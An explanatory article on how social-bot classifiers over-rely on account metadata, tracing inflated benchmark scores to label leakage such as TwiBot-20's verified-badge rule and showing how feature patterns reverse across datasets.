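# Shortcut Features in Social-Bot Classifiers: Over-Reliance on Account Metadata

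## Social bots, account metadata and supervised classifiers

A social bot is a social-media account run wholly or partly by software. Some bots post generative art or announce world holidays. Others inflate a politician's follower count, promote a stock to raise its price or flood a hashtag. Researchers mostly detect bots with supervised classifiers, which learn from accounts already labelled "bot" or "human" and then label new ones.

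Many of these classifiers use account metadata, meaning the fields a platform stores about an account, such as its verified badge, follower count, creation date and profile entries. Metadata excludes the account's posts and its links to other accounts, so it includes the number of followers but not the list of who they are. A classifier over-relies on metadata when its classifications depend on these fields because of how researchers gathered the examples, rather than because the fields distinguish bots from people in general. Nearly all the evidence comes from Twitter, now X, which for years gave outsiders far more data than Facebook did.

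The definition above, which counts any account that is "totally or partially automated", comes from *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023). *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2015), an older and much-cited paper, defines a social bot more narrowly, as an algorithm that produces content and interacts with people while trying to emulate them and perhaps alter their behaviour. It is doubtful whether this definition includes a bot that announces itself as a bot. The disagreement arises partly because researchers have different interests. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) observes that computer scientists look at activity levels and automation, while social scientists care more about political and social effects.

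Partly automated accounts are the hardest to label. Researchers call accounts that mix software and human control "cyborgs", but they have not agreed on how much automation makes an account a cyborg. In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) ask whether the term covers a person who schedules posts with Tweetdeck, or a BBC account that posts automatically under occasional human oversight. The definition affects a classifier's measured error. If its developers count cyborgs as bots but an evaluator labels them human, every cyborg it flags counts as a false positive.

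The label "bot" varies slightly in meaning between datasets, partly because they differ on whether a bot must be malicious. In *TwiBot-20*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) set out to find only bots with malicious goals. The training collection that Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) assembled for *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection* includes 698 self-declared bots from a public archive, most of them presumably harmless.

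### From a stored record to a verdict

Suppose the Twitter account dana_48201973 was created on 1 March and a researcher looks it up on 10 April. The platform's record shows no verified badge, 12 followers, 600 accounts followed, 2,000 posts, 20 likes, no list memberships, and the default profile design.

Some entries go into the classifier as they stand, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The researcher computes others. The account is 40 days old, so it has posted 50 times a day, gained 0.3 followers a day and followed 15 accounts a day. Its follower-to-following ratio is 12/600, or 0.02. Its screen name has 13 characters, eight of them digits. Put in a fixed order, these numbers form the feature vector:

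(0, 12, 600, 2000, 20, 0, 1, 50, 0.3, 15, 0.02, 13, 8)

That vector is the classifier's only input. Feng and colleagues describe the general task as finding a function of an account's posts T, its stored properties P and its neighbourhood N of followers and followed accounts. The function's output should be as close as possible to the true label, which is 0 for a human and 1 for a bot. A metadata-only classifier uses only P.

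Many detectors use a random forest, a collection of decision trees. During training, an algorithm builds each tree by finding the field and cut-off that best separate the labelled bots from the labelled humans, then repeating the search within each resulting group. For example, a tree might test whether an account has fewer than 30 followers and, if so, whether it posts more than 20 times a day. If 83 of 100 trees classify the account dana_48201973 as a bot, its score is 0.83.

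Turning a score into a label of bot or human requires a threshold. At 0.5, this account counts as a bot. The choice of threshold matters more for accounts with scores near the middle. Yang and colleagues got the best results with a threshold of 0.48 on accounts like those in the training data, but 0.32 on datasets the model had never processed. An account scoring 0.40 would count as human at the first threshold and as a bot at the second.

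The labels may also be unreliable. They usually come from people looking at profiles, and Cresci reports an experiment in which hundreds of tech-savvy users recognised older bots 91% of the time but newer ones only 24%.

### The usual fields

Bloggers and marketing firms had proposed rules based on most of these fields before researchers tested them. *Fame for sale* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2015) tested these rules one at a time on 3,900 accounts. Half were human and half were fake followers, which are accounts that vendors create and sell to inflate a customer's audience, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared average field values for 1,387 humans and 1,045 bots in a public Twitter corpus. The table shows both sets of results beside the usual interpretation of each field. Katyal's follower and following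 counts are geometric means, calculated from the logarithms in the paper, so that a few celebrities do not dominate the averages.

| Field or derived feature | What analysts took it to reveal | Rule for "fake", and share of accounts it sorted correctly | Humans / bots in Katyal's corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified badge | Twitter has confirmed who stands behind the account | – | 46% / 1% have it |
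| Followers | People attract readers; throwaway accounts do not | Fewer than 30: 88.1% | about 9,800 / 175 |
| Following | Bots follow in bulk | – | about 400 / 18 |
| Posts | Accounts built for sale post next to nothing | Fewer than 50: 86.5% | – |
| Likes | People like others' posts; broadcasting bots only post | – | – |
| Lists | Users list only accounts that interest them | On no list: 75.5% | – |
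| Creation date | Spam accounts do not last, so active ones are young | – | 2,420 / 1,429 days old |
| Default profile design | Nobody personalised the page | – | 22% / 60% |
| Default image | Nobody uploaded a picture | Still there after two months: 49.6% | – |
| Screen-name structure | Scripts generate random strings and digits | – | 3% / 4% digits |
| Posts per day | No person types that much | – | 4.8 / 25.7 |
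| Follower-to-following ratio | Few people follow a bot back | Below one half: 72.1% | – |

Rules of thumb for spotting bots are only partly reliable. Checking for a default profile image, a common warning sign, was useless against bought followers because almost all of them had a picture. Flagging accounts that appear on no list caught 97% of the fakes but also about 46% of the humans, since many ordinary people are on no list. In Katyal's corpus, humans follow far more accounts than bots do, contrary to the usual assumption.

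The typical human account in that corpus has nearly ten thousand followers, and almost half of the human accounts are verified. These accounts are not representative of Twitter users, so a gap between the two columns may be due as much to which humans were chosen as to what bots are like.

### Why metadata became the standard input

Metadata is one of several kinds of evidence used to detect bots. Ferrara and colleagues list six classes of feature, including the timing of posts, their language and sentiment, and the shape of the network around an account. Classifiers use metadata largely because it is easy to collect. Twitter's application programming interface (API), which lets outside programs request data, returned an account's whole metadata record in one call. Under the limits that Yang and colleagues describe, one API key could retrieve these records for 8.6 million accounts per day.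 Botometer, a widely used detector that computes more than 1,000 features, also needed each account's latest 200 posts and its recent mentions, which limited it to 43,200 accounts a day, about 200 times fewer.

Researchers often did not need a separate API call to get an account's metadata, because Twitter attached the author's record to every post. That record showed the profile as it was at the time of posting, so they could run a detector on old archives. Yang and colleagues' metadata-only detector could score almost 900 million posts a day on one desktop computer, while public Twitter produced about 500 million.

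Restricting classifiers to features that were easy to collect seemed to reduce accuracy only slightly. Cresci and colleagues found that their best features for catching fake followers were also the hardest to collect, but a classifier restricted to easier ones still sorted more than 95% of their accounts correctly. In *Deep Neural Networks for Bot Detection* (2018), Kudugunta and Ferrara used just ten metadata fields to classify accounts, arguing that a model with few features trains faster, overfits less and can be interpreted by people. Their best model reached 99.81% accuracy after they rebalanced the training data. They acknowledged that the task, at least on that dataset, was "not particularly daunting". A single dataset cannot show whether the accuracy came from the quality of the fields or from how easy the dataset was.

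### Benchmark datasets and measures of success

Six datasets recur in this literature. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) describes the first four, among others.

- Caverlee-2011 holds 22,223 bots, which researchers lured with decoy "honeypot" accounts, and 19,276 humans.
- Cresci-2015 pairs 3,351 fake followers, which the researchers bought from three online vendors, with 1,950 humans they had checked. The 3,900 accounts of the rule test come from it.
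- Cresci-2017 combines several families of spam bot with fake followers, 10,894 bots in all, and adds 3,474 humans.
- TwiBot-20 covers 229,573 accounts from 2020, only some of them labelled, with labels that come partly from crowdworkers and partly from the verified badge.
- TwiBot-22 has a million accounts and the links between them. Hand-written rules and older classifiers supplied its labels, according to *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025), and its makers, in *TwiBot-22* (2022), used it in a comparison of 35 detectors.
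- Fox-2023, or fox8-23, contains 1,140 accounts from a botnet that probably wrote its posts with ChatGPT, plus 1,140 humans. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) recounts how stray posts containing the phrase "as an ai language model" gave the network away.

Papers grade classifiers on these sets with four main measures. Take a test set of 1,000 accounts, 200 of them bots, and this result, known as a confusion matrix:

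| | Flagged as bot | Passed as human |
|---|---|---|
| 200 bots | 120 | 80 |
| 800 humans | 40 | 760 |

Accuracy is the share of all accounts the classifier labels correctly, here (120 + 760)/1,000, or 88%. That is only 8 percentage points better than labeling every account as human, which would score 80%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, 120/160 or 75%, and recall is the share of bots that are flagged, 120/200 or 60%. This gives an F1 of 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. F1 leaves out the 760 humans correctly passed, so it can be misleading when bots are the majority. For example, a classifier that flags every account in Cresci-2017 gets an F1 of 0.86.

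Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bots caught and the share of humans correctly passed. A classifier that catches 60% of bots and correctly passes 95% of humans has a balanced accuracy of 77.5%. Flagging every account, or none, always gives 50%, so balanced accuracy can be compared between datasets with different proportions of bots and humans.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human. If three bots score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two humans score 0.5 and 0.1, the bot scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a lower value means the classifier tends to score humans higher than bots.

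These numbers don't automatically carry over to a live platform. Hays and colleagues note that Twitter once estimated that bots made up less than 5% of its monetizable users. If the classifier above kept its error rates on 10,000 accounts, of which 500 were bots, it would catch 300 bots and wrongly flag 475 humans as bots, and its precision would fall from 75% to 39%.

### Shortcut features and distribution shift

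That calculation favored the classifier by assuming that its error rates stay constant. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut feature as one that helps a model on test data drawn in the same way as its training data but not on data drawn differently. In bot detection, a shortcut feature is an input that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold where people use the classifier.

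Medical imaging provides an example of a shortcut feature. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test whether networks that detect pneumonia would work at hospitals outside their training data. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that staff placed on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could guess fairly well from the hospital alone, with little regard to the lungs. Its guesses were much less accurate at a new hospital.

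The move to the new hospital is a distribution shift, meaning that the model is applied to cases that differ from those it trained on. In a similar study of COVID-19 X-rays, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half their predictive performance on scans from a second source.

The usual test on a random held-out part of the data cannot expose such a shortcut, because the held-out scans carry the same tokens as the rest. Researchers can expose it with a cross-dataset test, training on some datasets and testing on one that was collected separately. In bot detection, the counterpart of the metal token is any profile field that depends on how researchers found or labelled an account. The verified badge in TwiBot-20 is the clearest example.

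## How labelling rules made the verified badge stand in for the answer

Before Twitter began selling its verified badge by subscription in late 2022, it gave the badge to accounts it judged authentic and notable, a system now known as legacy verification. The legacy badge confirmed that an account belonged to the politician, company or newspaper it named, but it did not show whether software wrote the posts. But the labelling rules for TwiBot-20 counted every account with a badge as human. About 60% of the humans in the dataset had one, so a classifier could score well by checking only the badge.

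### The making of TwiBot-20

Feng and colleagues collected the accounts between July and September 2020, starting from 40 "seed" accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sport. Some were famous accounts, such as @SpeakerPelosi, @amazon, @samsmith and @StephenCurry30, which they chose for their prominence rather than their badges. Others belonged to ordinary people who had commented on relevant posts or were active in relevant hashtags. Hays and colleagues describe the seeds as well known and verified, but that fits only the famous ones.

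A program ran a breadth-first search from each seed. It gathered the accounts the seed followed and the accounts that followed the seed, repeated this for each of those accounts, and stopped three steps from the seed. The search did not filter accounts by profile. It probably still picked up more verified accounts than a random sample would, because it started near famous people and, as Hays and colleagues expect, many verified users follow one another.

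For the labels, Feng and colleagues hired annotators through the crowdsourcing company Appen and assigned five to each account. The annotators read a guide to five signs of a bot, which included unoriginal posts, repeated identical posts and links to phishing or advertising. They could also answer "undecided". The researchers mixed in test questions with obvious answers and kept only the annotators who got more than 80% of them right. After 33 days they had 63,816 judgments. They did not consider these reliable enough alone, so they set the final labels in this order:

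1. If Twitter had verified the account, they labelled it human.
2. If at least four of the five annotators agreed on any other account, they used that answer.
3. If the annotators disagreed more than that, they sent the account a simple question by direct message and judged it by any reply.
4. If the account was still undecided, the research team examined it, and discarded it if they could not reach a consensus.

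This left 11,826 labelled accounts, 5,237 of them human and 6,589 bots.

Because the badge took precedence, a verified account went into the dataset as a human even if all five annotators thought it was a bot. The researchers could discard an unverified account as too ambiguous, but not a verified one. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, at least four of the five will give the right answer for about 74% of accounts, and roughly a quarter of unverified accounts will go on to the direct messages and the team's own review. If the researchers began with 100 real people, half of them verified, and discarded a third of the unverified ones, the verified share would rise from 50% to 60%. These numbers are only an illustration, but discarding unverified people can only raise the verified share of the humans who remain.

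TwiBot-20 labelled verified accounts as human because Twitter had checked who was behind them, and the dataset was meant to include only malicious bots, which would rarely have passed that check. The rule is harder to defend if any partly automated account counts as a bot, since a verified news outlet that posts its headlines automatically would then be mislabelled as human. Hays and colleagues also note that neither label may suit an account that represents an institution, such as a company.

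Feng and colleagues checked their labels against each account's "reputation", its followers divided by the sum of its followers and the accounts it follows. About 60% of the bots scored below 0.5 and humans tended to score higher, which the researchers took as a sign that the labels were trustworthy. But the check was not independent of the labelling rules. Famous accounts have many followers and follow few people, so labelling all verified accounts human would have raised the human scores even if the annotators had labelled everyone else badly.

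Label leakage occurs when a classifier's input includes information that researchers also used to select or label the accounts. The verified badge causes label leakage in TwiBot-20 because the researchers used it to assign labels and also left it in the account records that classifiers take as input.

### One question against the best published models

Hays and colleagues tested how much of the accuracy on standard datasets a very simple classifier could reproduce. They trained decision trees of depth one to four on each of 11 datasets that several peer-reviewed papers had used. A tree of depth one classifies every account by a single yes/no test, and a tree of depth four applies at most four such tests to each account.

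They tested the trees on accounts left out of training. For TwiBot-20 they used the dataset's own training and test split. For the others they used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each in turn. When a shallower tree came within 2.5% of the best tree, they reported the shallower one. They compared each tree with the highest published accuracy and F1 they could find, even when these came from different models, and gave the tree only the kinds of input that the best published model had used.

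| Dataset | Human and bot accounts | Questions per account, at most | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Points behind best published accuracy / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20 | Found by following links from seeds | 1 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 5 / 3 |
| Cresci-2017 | Spam bots, fake followers, humans | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 2 / 2 |
| Midterm-2018 | Posted about the 2018 US elections | 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1 / – |
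| Pan-2019 | Mostly earlier datasets combined | 2 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 3 / 4 |
| Caverlee-2011 | Lured bots, and humans | 2 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 8 / 7 |
| Cresci-2015 | Bought followers, and humans | 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 / 1 |
| Feedback-2019 | Reported as errors by Botometer users | 3 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 1 / 15 |
| Stock-2018 | Posted about company shares | 3 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.80 | – / – |
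| Gilani-2017 | Sampled from Twitter's live stream | 3 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 9 / 11 |
| Rtbust-2019 | Retweeted Italian posts | 4 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 22 / 14 |
| Yang-2013 | Spammers of malicious links, and humans | 4 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 3 / 19 |

The tree's accuracy was within ten percentage points of the published figure on nine of the ten datasets that had one, and within five points on seven. The F1 gaps were sometimes larger. On Yang-2013, where more than 90% of the accounts are human, the tree missed many bots. When the researchers trained a tree of depth four on a balanced subsample, it came within 3% of the best F1.

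On Cresci-2017, checking whether an account had used the word "earthquake" was enough to reach 98% accuracy. The dataset's human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters. When someone tweeted the word, an automated account replied and asked for more information, and the researchers later treated an answer as proof that the user was human. This method made the word common among the human accounts, which is the same kind of leakage as with the badge, but through posts rather than metadata.

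Rtbust-2019 was the clearest exception. Its best published model used the time between an account's retweets, data that Hays and colleagues did not have. But the dataset's makers had found the bots by their suspicious retweet timing, so the model's lead may be partly due to label leakage.

On TwiBot-20, checking only whether an account was verified gave an accuracy of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.86. This was about as good as the best of the eight detectors that Feng and colleagues tested on their new dataset. That detector, a random forest by Yang and colleagues, used only metadata, with 20 features including the badge, and reached an accuracy of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.85.

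Later detectors did somewhat better. Of the 35 that *TwiBot-22* compared, eight scored above 82% on TwiBot-20, and the best reached 86.9%. Most of these eight also used the links between accounts. When *TwiBot-22* removed the network component from two of them, their accuracy on TwiBot-20 fell from 85.7% and 86.6% to 82.6%, within a point of the badge rule. The test accounts were not exactly the same, and similar accuracy does not prove that a model uses the badge, but it suggests that the posts and the rest of the profile added little to what the badge already gave.

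### The arithmetic of the badge rule

The three scores that Hays and colleagues report for the badge rule are enough to work out how common the badge was in each group. Out of 100 accounts in TwiBot-20, about 55 are bots and 45 are human. Let r be the share of bots that the rule flags, and s the share of humans that it correctly passes. The accuracy and balanced accuracy then give two equations:

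0.55r + 0.45s = 0.82

(r + s)/2 = 0.80

From the second equation, s = 1.6 − r. Substituting this into the first gives 0.10r + 0.72 = 0.82, so r = 1 and s = 0.6. The rule flags every bot and passes 60% of humans.

Because the published scores are rounded, these equations alone would also allow a slightly lower r. But the labelling procedure settles the question, since it made every verified account human and so left no verified bots. With r fixed at 1, a balanced accuracy of 0.80 means that about 60% of the humans were verified. The rule's results on 100 accounts are therefore:

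| | Not verified, flagged as bot | Verified, passed as human |
|---|---|---|
| 55 bots | 55 | 0 |
| 45 humans | 18 | 27 |

The rule gets 55 + 27 = 82 accounts right. Its precision is 55/73, or 75%, and its recall is 100%, which gives an F1 of 110/128, or 0.86. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 100% and 60%, or 80%. All three match the published figures.

The rule that every unverified account is a bot has perfect recall only because the researchers labelled no verified account a bot. All its errors are people without a badge. These are the people a detector is most likely to misjudge on a real platform, where most users were never verified.

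Setting aside the 27 verified accounts leaves 73, of which 55 are bots, so flagging all 73 would be right 75% of the time. A model with an overall accuracy of 87%, about what the best published model had reached, gets 87 of the 100 accounts right. If it correctly classifies the 27 verified accounts as human, it gets 60 of the other 73 right, or 82%. That is only about seven points better than flagging every account that the badge does not already decide.

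In *Why a bot is undetectable?*, Lopez-Joya, Diaz-Garcia and colleagues trained a random forest on TwiBot-20, using metadata and averages such as the number of links and hashtags per post. In a test on 543 humans and 640 bots, the forest correctly passed 378 humans and caught 590 bots, for a total of 968 out of 1,183 accounts. If 60% of those humans were verified, the badge rule would pass about 326 of them and catch all 640 bots, for a total of 966. The forest would then have almost the same overall accuracy as the rule, recognising about 50 more humans but missing 50 bots.

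They also used SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from individual features, and found that verification was a strong sign of a human account. This is more direct evidence than the similar accuracy that a model used the badge, but it concerns only one model.

### TwiBot-22 and the human-only datasets

TwiBot-22 used the badge less directly, but for both choosing and labelling accounts. *TwiBot-22* reports that collection began in January 2022 with a single seed, the account of the AI conference NeurIPS. Each step retrieved up to 1,000 followers of an account and 1,000 accounts it followed, and added six of them to the dataset. A program chose the six using one of two sampling methods and a metadata field picked at random from seven, one of which was the badge.

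The two methods were meant to make the dataset more varied. When the program picked the badge, one method added equal numbers of verified and unverified neighbours. The other added neighbours with the opposite status to the current account, so an unverified account led to verified ones. Both methods would tend to over-represent verified accounts where they were a small minority. In the finished dataset, 95,398 of the million accounts (9.5%) were verified.

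The labels came from several sources. Researchers in the makers' group labelled 1,000 randomly chosen accounts, with five people judging each. The makers also wrote eight labelling rules, based on features such as spam keywords and verified status, and trained seven classifiers on part of the 1,000 hand-labelled accounts. Three of the classifiers used metadata such as creation time, follower count and name length. A program called Snorkel estimated how reliable each source was and combined their labels. A neural network trained on the result then labelled all the accounts.

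The badge was therefore only one vote among many, and checking for it cannot reproduce these labels as it can in TwiBot-20. Even if every verified account in TwiBot-22 were labelled human, the badge rule would classify at most 95,398 humans and 139,943 bots correctly, or 23.5% of the million accounts. It would wrongly flag more than 760,000 people as bots. The same rule comes near the best published accuracy on TwiBot-20, but it does far worse than guessing on TwiBot-22 because only about 11% of the humans there could have had a badge.

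Leakage remains in TwiBot-22, but it is spread over more fields. The dataset's makers used follower count and account age to choose accounts, and metadata classifiers then helped to label them. A metadata detector tested on TwiBot-22 is therefore graded partly on whether it agrees with other metadata detectors. How much this raises its score is unclear. The metadata-only random forest of Yang and colleagues had an F1 of 0.85 on TwiBot-20 but only 0.37 on TwiBot-22, so the labels are evidently not easy to recover from metadata, although the smaller share of bots in TwiBot-22 would lower F1 by itself.

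The evidence that TwiBot-22's labels are better than TwiBot-20's is weaker than it looks. *TwiBot-22* reports that its labels matched the experts' on 90.5% of the hand-labelled accounts set aside for testing, and compares this with an 80% standard for TwiBot-20. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* repeats the difference as a 10.5% gain in accuracy. But the 80% appears to be the score TwiBot-20's annotators had to beat on test questions, not the share of final labels that were correct. Better evidence comes from a separate study in which six researchers judged 500 accounts from each dataset and agreed more often with TwiBot-22's labels.

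Some datasets contain only human accounts, which researchers chose because they were famous or verified. Celebrity-2019 contains 5,918 celebrity accounts, which Hays and colleagues describe as verified. Yang and colleagues built verified-2019 from 1,987 verified accounts in Twitter's live stream to balance two datasets that contained only bots, one of bought followers and one of self-declared bots. If they had combined these sets without any correction, the badge would have separated humans from bots almost perfectly.

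The researchers changed the badge to "false" for all 1,987 accounts before using them, because it was one of their 20 features. This safeguard against label leakage came more than three years before the shallow-tree results, and it stops a model from learning from these accounts' badges. But the accounts are still not typical of people on Twitter. They have the audiences and posting histories of accounts that Twitter considered notable, and a model can learn from those instead.

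*Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (2020) describes a dataset whose makers made the same assumption without the badge, treating all accounts belonging to American and German politicians as human. These accounts are easy to find and unlikely to be malicious bots, but staff or software may run them, and they differ from ordinary users' accounts as much as celebrities' accounts do.

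### The dispute over the badge rule

Cresci and colleagues responded to the shallow-tree experiment in a paper posted in 2023 and revised in July 2025. Several of them had made the datasets and detectors in question. Cresci led the work on Cresci-2015 and Cresci-2017, and Yang and Menczer helped make verified-2019. They know the field's methods well, but they have a stake in the argument.

Their first objection is that the badge rule depends on label leakage, so it would fail on new accounts like any other shortcut. They argue that such a rule is unrealistic, and that its high score makes more general detectors look weaker than they are.

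Hays and colleagues themselves suggest that the badge result may be an artifact of sampling and labelling. They use the rule to diagnose the dataset, and they stress that they do not recommend simple rules as bot detectors. Any classifier trained on TwiBot-20 with the badge among its inputs can exploit the same leakage, so the objection that the rule is leaky is also a reason to doubt the scores of more complex models on this dataset.

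Cresci and colleagues also call the comparison unfair because it tests a specialised, possibly overfitted model against general-purpose ones on the specialised model's own training dataset. This objection applies to Botometer, which its developers had trained on other accounts and which reached only 56% accuracy when Feng and colleagues tried it on TwiBot-20. It does not apply to the best published model in the TwiBot-20 comparison, a type of neural network called a relational graph transformer. *TwiBot-22* reports that this model reached 86.6% after training on TwiBot-20 itself, so it had the same advantage as the badge rule. Cresci and colleagues also accept that the method "can highlight biases in certain datasets", which is what its authors mainly use it for.

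They have a stronger case about how far the results extend. The experiments used decision trees and random forests, which are supervised classifiers. Other detectors need no labelled accounts and look for groups that behave alike, for example by posting in the same order or at the same times. The shallow-tree results don't show whether these detectors work, or that supervised detectors must fail everywhere. Hays and colleagues did find, however, that random forests trained on one dataset often did little better than guessing on another.

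Cresci and colleagues also complain that the critics present old problems as new and leave out earlier research, which is only partly right. Researchers had warned for years that detectors did not transfer well, and the masked badge in verified-2019 shows that some had acted on the danger of leakage. But Hays and colleagues cite several of those warnings and write that researchers in the field do not consider bot detection solved. Their more specific contribution was to trace high scores on particular datasets to specific collection and labelling decisions.

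The most substantial disagreement is about whether better datasets are possible. Cresci and colleagues attribute much of the bias in bot datasets to the bots themselves. Bots often belong to botnets, groups of accounts that one operator creates and controls for a common purpose. Accounts in a botnet resemble one another, so any dataset that contains one will have peculiarities that a classifier can exploit, however carefully researchers build the dataset. Researchers also cannot draw a random sample of all bots, because operators try to hide them and nobody knows how many botnets remain undiscovered.

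This convincingly explains why fake followers from one vendor look alike, but not the badge in TwiBot-20, which set the human accounts apart. Sixty percent of them were verified because of how the researchers chose seeds and searched around them, and because they labelled verified accounts automatically while discarding some unverified ones. The researchers could have put verified accounts through the same votes, messages and reviews as other accounts, or left the badge out of the classifiers' input, without knowing anything about undiscovered botnets.

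## Follower counts, account age and other fields: patterns that reverse between datasets

The verified badge became a shortcut in TwiBot-20 because of one labelling rule. The cause is usually harder to see for other fields. Researchers often collected a dataset's bots and humans in different ways, so the two groups differed in account age, follower count or activity for reasons that had little to do with automation. A classifier trained on that dataset learns these differences, which may be absent or reversed in another dataset.

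### How collection shaped each field

Creation date is a strong predictor in Caverlee-2011, a dataset for which researchers used decoy accounts to attract bots. Hays and colleagues trained a two-question decision tree on this dataset, and it relied on creation date. They attribute the pattern to how the bots were caught. The decoys ran for about eight months from December 2009, and spam accounts rarely last long because users report them and Twitter suspends them. Very few of the spam accounts were therefore created more than a month before the collection began. *Detection and impact estimation of social bots in the Chilean Twitter network*, which summarises the original decoy study, adds that new accounts took over from old ones during a campaign.

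Spam in 2010 may have come mostly from young accounts, but a decision tree stores this pattern as a fixed date. A rule such as "created after November 2009 means bot" would flag everyone who joined Twitter later.

Using an account's age instead of its creation date only partly solves the problem, because age depends on when researchers collected the record. Yang and colleagues call age an artifact irrelevant to bot behaviour, and found that including it lowered their model's accuracy. They still used it to calculate rates such as posts per day. A model given dana_48201973's post count of 2,000 and her rate of 50 posts a day can in principle calculate that the account is 40 days old.

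Creation dates can also leak into the labels. Yang and colleagues identified the bots in Midterm-2018 by suspicious correlations in the accounts' creation and posting times. A classifier given creation dates for this dataset therefore has part of the evidence used to label it.

Follower counts depend on what the bots are for. The bought accounts in Cresci-2015 existed to follow others, and few people had reason to follow them back, so "fewer than 30 followers" worked well as a test for fakes. For Gilani-2017, researchers decided the follower counts in advance by sorting accounts from Twitter's live stream into groups by audience size and sampling from each group. Students then labeled the accounts. *LOBO* (Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2018) lists the groups as roughly 1,000, 100,000, one million and ten million followers. The 30-follower rule would classify every one of those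 bots as human.

The pattern for likes also differs between datasets. In the metadata model of Yang and colleagues, a high number of likes made an account more likely to be classified as human. But Hays and colleagues found that most accounts in Pronbots-2019, a set of bots that posted links to pornographic sites, had liked several tweets, while other spammers had not. A model trained on those other spammers would tend to miss the Pronbots accounts if it had learned that bots do not like posts.

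The posting client is the program that sent a post, such as Twitter's own phone app or a scheduling tool. Twitter recorded it with each post, so it is not strictly account metadata, but it can act as a shortcut in the same way. In *On the efficacy of old features for the detection of new bots*, De Nicola, Petrocchi and Pratelli (2025) calculated the share of each account's latest 400 posts that came from unofficial clients. They gave this one number to five learning algorithms, and separately tried ordinary profile fields such as follower count and account age, always training and testing on parts of the same collection. The table gives balanced accuracy.

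| Bots | Humans | Client alone, five algorithms | Profile fields, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared bots | Celebrities | 0.95–0.96 | 0.99 |
| Self-declared bots | Verified accounts | 0.93–0.96 | 0.98 |
| Bought followers | Verified accounts | 0.50–0.51 | 0.86 |
| Bots posting about company shares | Others posting about shares | 0.56–0.64 | 0.80 |
| Bots retweeting Italian posts | Others retweeting Italian posts | 0.51–0.60 | 0.78 |

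Self-declared bots post through their programmers' own software and have no reason to hide it, so a classifier can identify them by their client. The same feature was useless for detecting bought followers, which did not post through third-party clients, even though the human accounts in both comparisons were the same verified ones. An unofficial client is real evidence of automation, but it becomes a shortcut when self-declared bots supply most of the training examples and the classifier then has to detect other kinds of bots.

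The profile fields also did best where the bots and humans came from separate collections, and worst in the last two rows, where researchers drew both groups from the same stream of posts.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Hays and colleagues tested whether patterns like these carry over between datasets by training a random forest of 100 trees on each benchmark dataset and testing it on each of the others. As input they used only the four counts that nearly all the datasets share: followers, accounts followed, posts and list memberships. For the two datasets without list memberships, they used the other three counts.

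The forests did well on held-out accounts from the dataset they were trained on. On other datasets, most did no better than random guessing or giving every account the same label, and some had a balanced accuracy well below 0.5. The choice of features and model does not seem to explain this, because the results were similar when the researchers used every feature shared by each pair of datasets and when they replaced the forests with shallow trees.

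A balanced accuracy below 50% means that a pattern has reversed. Suppose the bots in the training dataset post heavily on Twitter, and the forest learns to label any account with more than 1,000 posts as a bot. The test dataset has 100 bought followers, of which 5 have more than 1,000 posts, and 100 humans, of whom 60 do. The rule catches 5% of the bots and correctly passes 40% of the humans, for a balanced accuracy of 22.5%. The number of posts still separates the two groups, but in the opposite direction from the one the forest learned.

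Yang and colleagues had already found reversals with their 20 metadata features. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, the AUC fell below 0.5 for some pairs, which changing the threshold cannot fix. They suggest that this happened partly because different teams labelled the datasets by different standards. They also suggest that 20 features capture only a small part of what an account does, so apparent contradictions might disappear with more information. They found no clear correlation between how easily other models could classify a dataset and how well a model trained on it worked on other datasets.

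Training on many datasets at once may not cancel out the quirks of each. Echeverría and colleagues tested this in 2018 with their "leave one botnet out" method, which trains a classifier on every family of bots except one and then tests it on that one. Their classifier used 30 features from profiles and posts. When trained on all the families, with 500 accounts from each of the larger ones, it was about 94% accurate. In a family it had not trained on, it caught only 58% of the bots on average, ranging from 98% for one family to less than 1% for another, a group of spam bots.

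The classifier learned to recognise that group once it had a few examples. It caught 72% of the group after training on eight of its accounts, and 95% after 32. This suggests that the accounts were very similar, and that the classifier learned traits specific to the group and little about bots in general.

Hays and colleagues did the same with whole datasets, training a random forest on all but one and testing it on the remaining one.

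| Dataset left out | Balanced accuracy on the training datasets | Balanced accuracy on the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2017 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Cresci-2015 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Midterm-2018 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Yang-2013 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Caverlee-2011 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Feedback-2019 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
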